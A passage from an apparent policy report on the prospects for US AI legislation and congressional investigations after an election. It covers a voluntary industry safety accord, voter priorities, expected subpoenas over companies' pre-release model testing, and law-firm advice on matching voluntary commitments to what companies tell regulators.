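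Trump might sign a bill. Hashim thinks the election defeat could lead Trump to change advisers, and that AI companies will tone down their opposition to regulation. The accord could also help, because its signatories have accepted outside audits in principle and mentioned turning their promises into law. But it would favor a bill based on those promises, and that bill would be much weaker than the one Hashim expects.

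Voters in both parties wanted Congress to focus on costs and Iran rather than AI, according to the Associated Press' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (2026). WilmerHale still expects AI to top the agenda, which could happen if party leaders care about it more than most voters do. Legislation on utility costs or data centers would fit voters' priorities better than legislation on safety testing.

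Investigations are more certain than laws because they don't need the president's signature. Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026) predicts that AI and data centers will be prominent in these investigations. In *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, Hendrix and Jackson (2026) are keeping a list of the inquiries lawmakers have announced, including one into the chip maker Nvidia and the Commerce Department.

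WilmerHale expects lawmakers to also ask how companies test their models before release. The firm advises its clients to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators. Congress could therefore use subpoenas to check whether the companies that signed the September accord are keeping their promises, even if it never makes those promises law.
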